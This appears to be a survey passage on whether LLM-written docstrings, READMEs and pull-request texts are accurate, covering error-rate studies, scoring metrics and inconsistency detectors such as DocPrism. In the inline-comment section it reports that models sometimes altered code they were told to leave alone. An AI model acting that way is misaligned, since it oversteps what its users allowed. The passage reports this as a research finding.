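# The reliability of docstrings, READMEs and pull-request reviews written by language models

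## What the models write, and what it means for the text to be reliable

Programmers write comments that explain what a piece of code does, READMEs that introduce a project to newcomers, notes that describe a change, and reviews of one another's changes. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, now produce all of these. Their prose is usually fluent, but it is hard to check automatically whether it is true, because a computer runs the code and ignores the prose around it.

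### One change, four texts

Take a small invented case. A Python program has a function, `get_setting`, that looks up a user's settings by name. A developer changes it to fetch the value from a shared store and asks a model to add an explanation:

```python
def get_setting(name):
    """Return the value of a setting, or None if it does not exist."""
    return store.read(name)
```

The line in triple quotation marks is a docstring, a comment attached to a function or class that describes what it does, what it takes and what it returns. This one wrongly gives the result for a missing setting as the empty value `None`. The code of `store.read`, which is in another file, raises an error when there is no setting of that name, so a program that asks for a missing setting stops.

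Most readers of a docstring are other programmers who want to use the function. In *The Paradox of Function Header Comments*, Oxenhorn, Mor and colleagues asked 367 developers what they read first when they need a function that someone else wrote. The header comment was the first choice of 56%, and the code was the first choice of 36%. Most of those who start with the comment agreed that one can usually use the function without reading the code, and they value the description of the return value most. So a programmer who trusts the invented docstring will write a check for `None`, and the program will crash for the first user who lacks the setting.

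The project also has a README, a document that introduces the code repository (the project's files and their history) and explains how to install and use it. The README is often the first thing a visitor sees, according to GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code. People use it to decide whether to adopt the project, then copy its commands into their own machines. Few of them have opened the code, so most would struggle to notice a mistake.

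To get the change accepted, the developer opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of code changes that others review before anyone merges it into the main version. It contains a diff, which shows the lines added and removed, and a PR description, a title and text that tell reviewers what the change does and why. A PR summary is a generated version of that description. Reviewers use the description to decide where to look. If the description of the `get_setting` change reads "internal clean-up, behaviour unchanged", a hurried reviewer may skip the one line that matters.

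Reviewers respond with review comments, in which they point out problems, ask questions or suggest changes. The author revises the code, argues, or dismisses the comment, and someone merges the pull request once the reviewers are satisfied. In this example, a useful comment would be that `store.read` raises an error for unknown names. A bad one might be a request to guard against a failure that cannot occur, which could waste an hour of the author's time or lead the author to add unnecessary code. A model can also fail as a reviewer by overlooking a real defect in code or prose, whoever or whatever wrote it. This is a different kind of failure from writing a false sentence.

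Language models now routinely take part in pull-request review. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, from March 2026, its assistant Copilot alone accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, and 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on a pull request they were reviewing. Sometimes models both write and review the pull request. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) covers 2.83 million pull requests written by coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and change code over many steps. Of those pull requests, 8.8% received at least one AI review. The underlying counts are lower bounds, since they include only tools that leave a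 recognisable signature.

The evidence on code comments is thinner. Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, collected 35,361 comments from December 2022 to March 2026 that openly mention the use of an AI tool. Most of them credit the tool with code, and the collection misses generated docstrings that developers paste in without mentioning the tool. It therefore shows that developers use generated docstrings, but not how often.

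### What the model has to go on

A model that writes a docstring may receive only the function itself. For `get_setting`, that is a single line of working code, which doesn't show what the store does with an unknown name. `None` is a sensible guess, because Python's standard dictionary lookup, `get`, returns it for an unknown key, but the guess is wrong here.

Yang, Simoulin and colleagues (2025), in *DocAgent*, measured one symptom of such guessing: mentions of functions, classes and other parts of a repository that do not exist. When GPT-4o mini received only the code snippet, 61% of the repository names in its docstrings were real. Their system first maps which pieces of code depend on which, and documents the dependencies before the code that uses them. One model then requests any further code it needs, another writes the docstring, and a third checks the draft. When the system used GPT-4o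 mini, 96% of the names were real. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so the percentages are out of date, and the extra checking may account for part of the gap. The measure is also lenient. The docstring of `get_setting` would pass because it mentions no invented function.

The natural input for a README would be the whole repository, but that is often too large or too full of irrelevant files. *The Illusion of Agentic Complexity in README.md Generation* (Saleh, Tesfay and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical solution. A model looks at the list of files and picks those that seem essential, such as configuration files and the core logic. A program splits these files at the boundaries of functions and classes and puts the pieces in a searchable index. In the simplest version of the system, a fixed set of queries, based on the sections a README usually has, then retrieves the pieces that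 go to the writing model. LARCH, an older tool used in the paper for comparison, works from a single file. In both systems, a file that isn't selected never reaches the writing model. Some of what belongs in a README was never in the code, such as where to get help and who maintains the project, both of which are on GitHub's list of usual contents.

A pull-request summary is based on the diff. According to GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot Chat, the summary leaves out any file with more than 400 added and deleted lines, and it does not update when the author later changes the pull request. A summary can therefore omit the largest part of a change or be out of date by the time of the merge. The diff is also a poor source for the reason behind a change, which is more likely to be in a bug report or known only to the author. Coding agents have more information to draw on. According to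 GitHub's *Application card* for its agents, Copilot's agent receives the task, carries it out, and then updates the pull-request description itself.

According to the same card, an automated review takes in the code changes, other context such as the pull request's title and description, and any instructions that the project has set. By March 2026 GitHub had rebuilt the reviewer so that it also retrieves material from the rest of the repository and reads linked issues and pull requests. In the invented case, a reviewing model that opens the store's file can find the contradiction, while one with only the diff is in the same position as the model that wrote the docstring. Because the reviewing model also reads the pull request's description, a false description can mislead it.

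The model has to guess anything that is not in its input, based on the names in the input and patterns from similar code in its training data. Many of these guesses are right, but the wrong ones are worded just as confidently, so the reader cannot tell them apart from the wording alone. A generated statement with no basis in the input, such as a reference to code that does not exist, is usually called a hallucination. Retrieval reduces the need to guess if the system fetches the right file.

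### Four meanings of "reliable"

Ordinary tests would not catch the false docstring. Python stores a docstring as plain text and never checks it against the code. A test compares what the function does with what the test's author expected. A test that looks up an existing setting passes. So does a test that looks up a missing setting, if its author has read the code and expects an error. The only test that would fail is one whose author relied on the docstring and expected `None` for a missing setting.

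Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026) build a checking tool on this idea in *CASCADE* and give a real example of the problem. In Apache's commons-lang, a widely used Java library, the documentation for a function called `startsWithAny` said that it ignored the difference between capital and small letters, but the function did distinguish between them. The comparison happened several calls further down, where someone reading only that function would not see it. The developers eventually corrected a single word in the comment.

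A failed test of this kind shows that text and code disagree, but not which is wrong. The team behind `get_setting` may have wanted `None` all along, in which case the new code is the mistake. In *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2025) found a function in the open-source project Hoppscotch that is documented as returning the highest index plus one but returns the highest index itself. They argue that deciding which to correct requires detailed knowledge of the project. Documentation-code consistency is agreement between the two, regardless of which is wrong when they disagree. Drift is the loss of that agreement when the code changes and its documentation does not.

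Factual accuracy requires more than consistency, because each statement must be true of the code or the outside fact it describes. A README and an installation script can give the same download address even though it stopped working last month. A docstring can also be both accurate and consistent but still mislead. A model given a function with a bug may describe the buggy behaviour faithfully, which makes the bug look intended.

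Completeness concerns what the text leaves out. "Return the value of a setting" would be true, but the programmer would discover only in practice that a missing name raises an error. Such gaps are common in human writing too. When Oxenhorn and colleagues asked what function comments usually lack, 16% of those who answered named exceptions, the errors a function can raise. Yang and colleagues score completeness by checking whether a docstring has the sections its function needs, such as arguments, return value and exceptions, so a section full of false statements still counts as present. Omissions are also harder to judge than errors, because documentation is supposed to be shorter than the code, and Xu and colleagues deliberately exclude omissions from their tool's reports.

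Researchers label these qualities differently, which makes scores hard to compare. Yang and colleagues define "truthfulness" as the share of mentioned names that exist, while *Remember Your Trace* (2026) defines it as a factual correctness score multiplied by a relevance score. The invented docstring could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

Run-to-run consistency means that a model reports the same findings when asked again about the same input. Kiecker and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini whether the `startsWithAny` comment contained an inconsistency, and it usually answered with a clear no. When they asked whether the comment and code were consistent, it sometimes also answered no, which contradicts the first answer. GPT-4.1 mini is a small model and the two questions were worded differently, so the case shows sensitivity to phrasing as much as instability between runs.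 A model can also repeat the same mistake every time, so a consistent answer isn't necessarily correct.

### Counting errors

Tools that look for errors need measures of their own. Suppose a tool checks 1,000 docstrings, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Docstring is wrong | Docstring is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool reports a problem | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Tool reports nothing | 20 | 855 | 875 |
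| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of cases examined that have the problem, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of real problems that the tool reports, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of the tool's reports that are correct, here 80 of 125, or 64%. The other 45 reports are false positives, which flag correct docstrings.

Precision depends heavily on the share of docstrings that are wrong. If the same tool runs on a better-kept project, where only 20 docstrings in 1,000 are wrong, it still catches 80% of them (16) and still flags 5% of the correct ones (49). Precision falls to about 25%, so three reports in four are false alarms. A precision figure from a test set with many planted errors is therefore a poor guide to the tool's precision on a codebase with few errors.

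Recall is harder to measure because somebody has to find the problems the tool missed. Xu and colleagues ran their tool on 1,991 functions from 20 popular open-source projects. It flagged 17% of them, and the researchers inspected the flags and judged 63% to be correct. Multiplying these figures gives a minimum prevalence of about 11%. The researchers did not inspect the unflagged functions, so the true prevalence could be higher, and the tool's recall on this set is unknown. Recall is also hard to measure for automated code review, because nobody has a full list of the defects in a real pull request.

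Checking by hand is slow; Xu and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes for each flagged function. Many studies therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or filters text in place of human raters. The judge's scores may also be unreliable, so a study has to report how closely they agree with human ratings of the same material. Otherwise, a high score may only mean that the judge is lenient.

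Agreement between model judges and people has been modest. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* by Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), the best judge, GPT-4-turbo, agreed moderately with people about the quality of code summaries but accepted half of the incorrect programs as correct. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* by He, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured how well each human rater agreed with the rest of the panel and compared this with the judge's agreement. The best judges from earlier studies fell short of the human raters overall on code summaries, messages that describe a change, and code readability. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, brought no consistent improvement.

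The human ratings are not a reliable standard either. Six people scored 400 of the messages from 0 to 4 on how well they captured what had changed, and all six gave the same score to only 8.5% of them. With so much disagreement, a judge's score can differ from the average rating and still be as defensible as any one rater's.

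## Docstrings and code comments: how often they are wrong and how this is tested

For most of the history of automatic comment generation, researchers scored a generated comment by how closely it resembled one that a person had written for the same code. This takes little effort, because open-source projects contain millions of commented functions and no one has to read the comments to score them. But the score doesn't depend on the code itself, so it can't show whether a comment is true.

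### Scoring by resemblance

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many of the words and short word sequences in the generated text also occur in the human text, as a share of the total, and penalizes texts that are too short. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its simplest form divides the length of that series by the length of the human text. Embedding similarity uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

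Suppose someone had documented `get_setting`, the invented function that raises an error for an unknown name, correctly: "Return the value of a setting, or raise an error if it does not exist." Two models offer these docstrings:

| Generated docstring | True? | Words shared with the human text | BLEU (of 100) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the value of a setting, or None if it does not exist. | No | 12 of 13 | 65 | 80% |
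| Look up a setting by name. Unknown names cause an exception. | Yes | 3 of 11 | 0 | 20% |

The false docstring scores much higher on word overlap, because it differs from the human text only on the point that matters, what happens to an unknown name. The true docstring shares no run of three words with the human text, so its plain BLEU score is zero. It would score better on embedding similarity, since "exception" and "error" mean much the same. The false docstring would probably still score high, because it is about the same subject and gets one detail wrong.

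These measures show the same weakness on real comments. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, checked 141 GPT-3.5 comments by hand and found that neither BLEU nor an embedding measure scored accurate and inaccurate comments significantly differently. BLEU can even rank systems in the opposite order from human readers. When Yang, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared nine systems in *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders*, GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest BLEU score, 11 out of 100, and the highest human ratings. Three older neural networks, trained on the same collection of human comments, scored about 22 and got the lowest ratings.

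### Testing a comment by running the code

A more direct check is to run the code and see whether it does what the comment says. Kang and colleagues call this document testing, and they built a version for comments on Java methods (functions that belong to a class). It has four steps:

1. A program collects the comment, the method's name and arguments, the constructors of its class, and a few existing tests that show how to set things up. It leaves out the body of the method, because a model that can read the code might write tests that fit the code instead of the comment.
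2. A language model breaks the comment into testable claims of the form "when this condition holds, the method does that".
3. For each claim, the model writes three tests.
4. The program adds the tests to the project's own, compiles them and runs them. It ignores any that do not compile. Passes count for the comment and failures count against it.

Their clearest success involved a generated comment much like the invented docstring. The comment described a method that looks up a value in a table by row and column. According to the comment, the method returns the empty value `null` if it does not recognise the column. The model turned this into a test that looks up a column called "UnknownCol" and expects `null`. The code raised an error instead, so the test failed, and a developer who reads the test can see which claim is false.

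A test can also fail because it is badly written. One correct comment warned that a method was out of date and might be removed in a future version. The model invented the further claim that calling the method would have no effect, and wrote a test that added a value and expected a count of zero. The count was one, so the test failed even though the comment was correct. In another case, the tests needed a data file that did not exist, and nearly all of them failed regardless of the comment's content.

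For this reason the method does not treat a single failure as proof. It only assumes that tests pass more often when the comment behind them is accurate. Write p for the chance that a test passes if the comment is accurate and q for the chance if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, each test changes the odds that the comment is accurate:

```
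odds after = odds before × (p / q)^passes × ((1 − p) / (1 − q))^failures
```

With invented values of 80% for p and 50% for q, a pass multiplies the odds by 1.6 and a failure multiplies them by 0.4, so two passes and one failure leave the odds almost unchanged. Taking logarithms turns the product into a score, passes − w × failures, where w is the number of passes that one failure cancels out, about 2 in this example.

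In the experiments, a much larger w worked better. Values above 10 all did well, and the main results use 100, so passes do little more than break ties. Kang and colleagues attribute this to their definition of accuracy, under which one false statement makes the whole comment inaccurate. A comment with nine true statements and one false one can produce many passes, and only the few failures reveal the problem.

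### Error rates of the models of 2023

The study used 180 public methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. StarCoder, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote a comment for every method, 540 in all. The first author compared each comment with the human-written one, the method, and the code that the method calls. The second author independently labelled a subset, and the two then agreed on final labels. The first author's original labels matched these in 87% of cases.

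At least half of StarCoder's comments contained a false statement, as did about a third of GPT-3.5's and a fifth of GPT-4's. The study's design probably raised these rates. The researchers picked the methods with the longest human comments, and such methods tend to do more, which leaves more to get wrong. They also gave the models only the method itself.

Kang and colleagues sorted GPT-3.5's mistakes into four types. The two most common concern what the code does. In one type, the comment misdescribes behaviour defined in other code, which more context could prevent. For example, one comment said that a returned object would include start and end positions in the source file, but the object has no such fields. In the other type, the comment misdescribes code the model was shown, so more context could not prevent the mistake. For example, a comment on a statistical function said that a zero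 or negative parameter causes an error, but the code returns "not a number".

The rarer types were references to things that do not exist, such as an `addOption` method that the relevant classes lack, and false accounts of what the developers intended. In one such false account, a generated comment allowed any compression method on a list, while the human comment allowed only four of them. Nothing in the documented method or its class revealed the limit. Document testing cannot be expected to find a mistake like this, and a better model might still make it.

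To see whether existing tools could have caught these errors, Kang and colleagues tried nine on the 141 GPT-3.5 comments that they could label without doubt. Four were detectors of inconsistency between code and comments, including one that asks the model whether the two agree. Four were similarity measures, and one was a detector of wrong chatbot answers. None had a statistically significant relationship with the comments' accuracy. A sample of 141 could be too small to reveal a weak relationship, but a useful filter would need a strong one. One similarity measure looked promising on these comments but did worse than chance on StarCoder's.

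Document testing was significantly related to accuracy in an analysis that excluded errors about intentions and non-existent references, but it was a poor filter. An accurate comment outscored an inaccurate one about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. One possible cut-off removed 46% of the inaccurate comments and kept 72% of the accurate ones. If 30 of 100 comments were wrong, about 67 would remain, 16 of them wrong, so the error rate would fall only to 24%. GPT-3.5 wrote the tests as well as the comments, and a current model would presumably write fewer bad tests.

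### What is known about newer models

These error rates are for older models. No comparable hand count seems to exist for the models of 2025 and 2026, but two studies from 2026 address the question indirectly.

Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, tested whether a model's summary of a program changed when the program did. They asked the model for a plain-English explanation of the original program, altered one detail, such as a comparison or a returned value, and asked again in a fresh session. The model passed if a person comparing the two explanations could tell what had changed in the program.

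In one test program, a method called `get_min` returns the first item of a heap, a list that keeps its smallest item at the front. An altered version returns the last item instead. GPT-4 described both versions as returning the smallest item, which is what the name suggests and what nearly every such method does.

On 150 altered versions of 50 short programs written by people, GPT-4 passed 49.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 passed 85.3%. GPT-5.2's explanations failed to reveal 22 of the changes. This failure rate of about 15% could overstate how often docstrings are wrong, because two true explanations still fail if neither is detailed enough to mention the altered part. The alterations also deliberately made the code depart from its familiar pattern, which ordinary code does less often. However, the programs were small, and larger or more complex code may be harder to explain. In a separate experiment,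 GPT-4's pass rate fell from 76.5% for single functions to 17.3% for multithreaded programs. That experiment did not include GPT-5.2.

Some models noticed that an altered program was wrong. When a sorting function split its list at a third of its length instead of half, GPT-4 called this a mistake and gave the correction. A docstring for such code could describe either what the code does or what it should do. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) examines docstrings for 318 methods with known bugs. A Gemini model and a Qwen model wrote them from a prompt designed to keep the bug out of the description. The bug still appeared in 15% of Gemini's docstrings and 21% of Qwen's, while 62% and 47%, respectively, described the correct behaviour, which the code did not yet have.

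Docstrings in that last group describe the code incorrectly, but they are the most useful for finding the bug. When the models then wrote tests, Gemini's 198 docstrings that described the correct behaviour accounted for 80 of the 100 bugs its tests found. The 48 that repeated a bug accounted for 24 of the 43 methods where the faulty code misguided the tests.

### Generated comments beside human ones

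An error rate means little without knowing how good the alternative is. Guelman, Leal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Quality of AI-Generated Source Code Comments*, compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's comments with the originals for 142 classes and 273 methods. The code came from three well-known Java projects, Spring Boot, Spring Framework and Guava, and from files newer than the model's training data, so the model could not have memorised the originals. It received only the class or method. Two of the authors, with six and seven years of experience as software engineers, scored every comment and settled their disagreements by discussion:

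| Score | Meaning | All | Classes | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Equivalent to the original, or better | 58.8% | 71.8% | 52.0% |
| 3 | Needs minor changes | 21.4% | 14.1% | 25.3% |
| 2 | Needs significant revision | 17.1% | 9.9% | 20.9% |
| 1 | Entirely incorrect | 2.7% | 4.2% | 1.8% |

Nearly half of the comments in the top row, 27.7% of the whole sample, added useful information that was not in the original. The BLEU score for the same comments, about 29 out of 100, did not reflect this.

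The 2.7% is far below the third of GPT-3.5's comments that Kang and colleagues found inaccurate, even though both studies used the same version of the model. Most of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. Guelman and colleagues reserve the lowest score for comments that are wrong as a whole. For example, the original comment for one Guava method says that it always throws an exception and leaves the map unmodified, while the generated one says that it replaces every value. A comment with one false detail could score 2 or 3, alongside comments that are merely incomplete. Their example of a 2 describes a waiting period before shutdown but leaves out what happens to tasks that arrive during it. The raters also consulted the code only when they thought it necessary, so they could have missed a false detail in a plausible comment. The study is therefore better evidence that generated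 comments are usable than that they are correct.

Its human comments were also unusually good, because they came from carefully maintained projects and the researchers replaced the 6% that either of them considered inaccurate. Generated comments would compare more favorably with those from an average project.

That is roughly the comparison that Yang, Mao and colleagues made, and there the models won. They took 4,985 methods from Java projects of 2015 and 2016 and had six language models describe each in one sentence. All six beat the human comments on every measure of fit with the code. Two of the models show the size of the difference:

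| Comments by | Flagged as inconsistent with the code | Code-search score (0 to 1) | Students' rating for consistency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.05% | 0.82 | 3.35 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.30% | 0.96 | 3.96 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.52% | 0.97 | 4.02 |

The flags come from a classifier, a small model trained on past revisions of Java projects to label a comment and a method as consistent or inconsistent. If a developer had changed a method and its comment together, the old comment and the new code counted as inconsistent in the training data. If the developer had changed only the method, the comment and the new code counted as consistent. On test examples of the same kind, the classifier was right 87% of the time, with a precision of 92% and a recall of 81%.

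Those figures imply that the classifier wrongly flags about 6% of consistent comments. At that rate, it would have flagged about 300 of GPT-4 Turbo's 4,985 comments even if all of them were consistent, but it flagged only about 26. It evidently responds differently to generated comments, so the 15.05% and 0.52% figures are not directly comparable. A possible reason is that models tend to restate the names and operations in the code, and this overlap may make the classifier more likely to label a comment consistent. Kang and colleagues had tried a detector built by the researchers who assembled this training data, and it could not tell accurate generated comments from inaccurate ones.

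The code-search score measures how well a comment identifies its method. A search model uses the comment as a query to find the method among 1,000, and the score is the average of one divided by the method's rank in the results. A specific comment scores well whether or not its details are right. For example, given the false docstring of `get_setting`, the model would probably still rank the correct function near the top.

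The students' ratings are the best evidence of the three. For each of 357 methods, at least two of 36 students with more than three years of programming experience rated the comments without knowing who or what had written them. They too preferred the models' comments. But they rated only short summaries, because the researchers limited the models to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and used only the first sentence of each human comment. Summaries this short have little room for the exceptions and special cases that Kang and colleagues found the models getting wrong. The study does support the claim that, by early 2024, a model's one-line summary fitted the code better than the average opening sentence of a comment in older open-source projects, where many comments had probably gone out of date. That is a good reason to generate summaries for a neglected codebase.

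Writing inline comments differs from writing docstrings because the writer must also decide which lines need one. Patil, Tirodkar and Gatfane (2025), in *Reliable Inline Code Documentation with LLMs*, removed the comments from 2,190 Python functions and had five models write new ones. Two scores compare these with the developers' comments, and no human raters took part. One measures whether the model commented on the same blocks of code as the developer, and penalises a missed block more than an extra comment. The other measures the embedding similarity between the two sets of comments.

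Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best, scoring 0.72 for placement and 0.49 for similarity, both out of a maximum of 1. CodeLlama, a much smaller model, scored 0.37 and 0.31. Showing the models three worked examples raised CodeLlama's placement score to 0.50 and hardly affected Claude's. Neither score measures whether a comment is true, although the paper's title includes the word "reliable". The paper counts a comment as "hallucinated" if the developer had left that block without one, even if the comment is accurate. It also reports that the models sometimes changed the code itself, even when they were instructed not to.

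### Newer scores, and which of them test truth

Researchers have since moved from measuring resemblance towards using rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an LLM judge applies one at a time. *Standards-Guided and Dependency-Aware Code-Level Documentation Generation* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) takes its criteria from an international standard for software documentation and from GitHub's style guide. GPT-5-mini extracted candidates from both texts, and the researchers merged them into 14 criteria from the standard and 12 from the guide. Their system, CodeDoc, includes the criteria in its prompt when it documents a function, and a judge then scores the result from 1 to 5 on each criterion.

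None of the 26 criteria is about whether the text is true, so the false docstring of `get_setting` would lose no points for the word `None`. The criteria include conciseness, clear titles, consistent formatting and cultural neutrality. Some make little sense for a docstring, such as font size or room for longer text in translation. The judge could not check for truth anyway, since its prompt contains the documentation and the criterion but not the code.

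Han and colleagues tested whether the scores are meaningful. They blanked out 20%, 40% and 60% of the official documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and the scores fell at each step. This shows that the judge detects missing text. To test whether it also detects false text, they would have had to replace true statements with false ones. They also had three graduate students score the documentation of 45 functions, and the judge's scores correlated well with theirs (0.72, where 1 would be perfect). But the students applied eight of the same criteria, so the agreement concerns qualities like conciseness and format. CodeDoc scored 3.72 on the standard's criteria and RepoAgent, an earlier tool, scored 3.18, but CodeDoc's writing model had the advantage of receiving those criteria in advance.

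In *LLM-Based Code Documentation Generation and Multi-Judge Evaluation*, Ghrab, Dhieb and colleagues (2026) had eight models write tutorial chapters about PyMedPhys, an open-source library for medical physics. Four LLM judges scored the chapters on nine criteria, including accuracy, faithfulness and hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.63 out of 5 for accuracy, GPT-5 nano 3.55, and Llama 4 Scout 3.02.

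These numbers are hard to interpret because they are the judges' opinions, not counts of errors, and the judges belong to the same model families as the writers. The paper also uses the hallucination score inconsistently. In the formula, a high value worsens the final score, but the discussion of the results says that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the highest value, has a low hallucination rate. Either the formula or the discussion must be wrong, so the hallucination scores can't show which model invented the most.

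A judge needs the code to assess whether a docstring is true. *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* (2025) tests a judge that receives the code and gives a single overall score, with or without a human comment for comparison. This method did as well as the earlier measures or better. But an overall score combines truth with style and completeness, so a fluent docstring with one false clause may still score well.

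Another approach is to check whether comments agree with each other. If one function passes a parameter to another under the same name, the two descriptions of that parameter should presumably match. In *CelloAI Benchmarks*, Atif, Chopra and colleagues (2026) found 18 such pairs in software that simulates a particle detector, and measured the embedding similarity of the generated descriptions in each pair. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, had the highest average, 0.68. The much larger gpt-oss-120b scored between 0.63 and 0.66, depending on the settings.

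This tests whether the documentation is coherent, which helps readers, but not whether it is true. If a model gives the wrong unit for an energy in both functions, the pair gets full marks, while a model that corrects the unit in only one of them loses points. The benchmark's other scores have similar limits. One checks that every parameter and return value has an entry, and another measures resemblance to comments by experts.

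Some newer methods do compare the content of a docstring with the code. In *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026), a model writes new code from the docstring and then judges whether it is equivalent to the original. If it is not, the model uses the differences to improve the docstring and tries again. The false docstring of `get_setting` should fail, because code written from it would return `None` for an unknown name. The vague "Return the value of a setting" might also fail, because the model would have to guess how to handle an unknown name, so the method can catch omissions too.

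The weak point of this test is that the model that wrote the code also judges whether it is equivalent to the original. Crupi and colleagues found that LLM judges often accept incorrect programs. Khatib and colleagues considered regenerating code from summaries and testing it, but decided against it because regeneration errors could hide the small differences they were looking for. If the original code has a bug, a docstring passes by describing the bug rather than the intended behavior.

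Running tests avoids the need for such a verdict. One successor to document testing, the checking tool by Kiecker and colleagues, works in much the same way. If all the tests pass, it reports only that it found too little evidence of an inconsistency, which is sensible because tests cover only a handful of cases. Another successor, *SpecForge* (2026), makes testing part of writing the documentation. Its prompt has the model document a module, derive tests from the documentation, and revise any text that the tests show to be ambiguous. However, the prompt includes the code, which Kang and colleagues had deliberately withheld so that the tests would follow the comment.

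## Finding comments that contradict the code

Suppose the developer of `get_setting` corrects its docstring to include the error raised for an unknown name. Months later, a colleague changes `store.read` to return `None` for unknown names. The docstring is now false again, although nobody has edited it. The colleague may never have opened the docstring's file, and the diff shows only the store's file, so a reviewer has little reason to think of the docstring.

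Comments also drift from the code within a single function. *Code Comment Inconsistency Detection and Rectification Using a Large Language Model* (Rong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Java method whose two parameters, `graph1` and `graph2`, became a single parameter, `g`, while the comment still listed the old two. Other comments are false from the start. In another of the paper's examples, someone apparently copied a line about read bandwidth and changed the variable's name to `write`, but left the comment about reading unchanged.

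### Whether coding agents keep documentation up to date

De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026), in *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 29,669 pull requests that five coding agents opened between December 2024 and August 2025. In 63.2% of them, the agent changed code but no documentation file. The share ranged from 48.1% for Claude Code to 72.8% for Devin. It was 77.5% for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, and 55.2% for new features.

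These figures do not measure how often documentation drifts from the code, because many changes, especially refactoring, need no new documentation. The study also counts only separate files, such as READMEs and change logs, so an agent that updated a docstring inside the code file counts as having documented nothing. There is no human baseline, so the agents may be no worse than people. Code files changed without documentation were a little more likely to need a bug fix within 90 days (16.6% against 14.9%), but the study did not control for the type of task.

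In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) used an overlapping collection and found that 41.5% of agents' pull requests changed documentation, counting those that changed nothing else. In pull requests with several commits that changed both code and documentation, agents changed the code first 4.7 times as often as they changed the documentation first. In 557 recorded working sessions, they found no case of an agent explicitly checking code against documentation.

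Neither study looks at docstrings, so we don't know how often agents leave them false. An agent that edits a function usually has the function's docstring in view, which should help. But for `store.read`, it would have to search for every docstring that depends on the old behaviour.

### Rules, tests and trained classifiers

The simplest detectors apply fixed rules, such as checking that every parameter a comment lists exists in the code. The tool @tComment reads comments in Javadoc, Java's standard format, but checks only statements about empty values and exceptions, using randomly generated tests to see whether the method behaves as described. Trained classifiers can check a wider range of statements, and some compare a comment with a change to the code instead of only the current version. But their training data labels a comment as inconsistent if a developer revised it along with the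 code, and this is often a mistake. Rong and colleagues print one training example in which the developer had only corrected spelling mistakes, such as "ether" for "either". Xu and colleagues report that human checks of a subset suggest 17% to 20% of the labels in the widely used dataset containing that example are wrong. None of the consistency detectors that Kang and colleagues tried could separate accurate generated comments from inaccurate ones.

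### Why a model flags almost everything

A general-purpose language model needs no such training data. A user can give it a function and its docstring and ask for any inconsistencies. Xu and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, and 52 Python functions that two of the researchers had labelled. Their scores imply that six of the functions were inconsistent with their docstrings, but the model flagged 94% of the 52.

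Most of the problems the model reported were omissions. A docstring is a summary, so it always leaves out something in the code, and a model asked to find inconsistencies will find these gaps. Xu and colleagues therefore separate incorrectness, where the documentation conflicts with the code or describes something the code does not do, from incompleteness, where the documentation leaves out something the code does.

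Their example of an omission comes from Tesseract, a program that reads text from images. One function is documented as returning the number at a given position in a list. The code first moves an internal pointer to the start of the list, which the documentation leaves out. Callers don't need to know this, but the model reported the omission as an inconsistency and warned of incorrect results.

An example of incorrectness comes from pandas, a Python library for data analysis. According to its docstring, the function `set_test_mode` stores a "True" each time a certain faster calculation method succeeds, but the code only switches a mode on or off and empties the list of results. Xu and colleagues count this as a documented feature that the code lacks. One could object that the docstring describes what happens elsewhere once the mode is on, so these judgements can depend on how strictly one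 reads the docstring.

Omissions explain only some of the mistaken reports. With the plain request, omissions made up 72% of the problems the model reported. A more careful prompt defined the categories, asked the model to quote the conflicting passages, and told it to leave out omissions. The share of omissions fell to 28%, but only 10% of the reports were correct, so most of the rest were wrong for other reasons. Results also depend on the wording and the input. Rong and colleagues tested GPT-4 on examples, half of them labelled inconsistent. Their precision and recall figures imply that it flagged about 69% of the examples when given a comment and the current code, and about 96% when given a comment and a code change.

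### How DocPrism sorts and filters the reports

DocPrism, the tool by Xu and colleagues, uses the same kind of model but changes the form of the answer:

1. A program sends the model one function and its documentation, and asks it to look for inconsistencies.
2. The model fills in a form with eight fields. The first two are a short summary of the documentation and a short summary of the code.
3. The other six fields are three pairs. Each pair has a yes-or-no question and a space to list the problems, with an explanation and the relevant passages.
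4. An ordinary program deletes everything listed under the third question. It highlights the remaining passages on a web page, next to the model's explanations.

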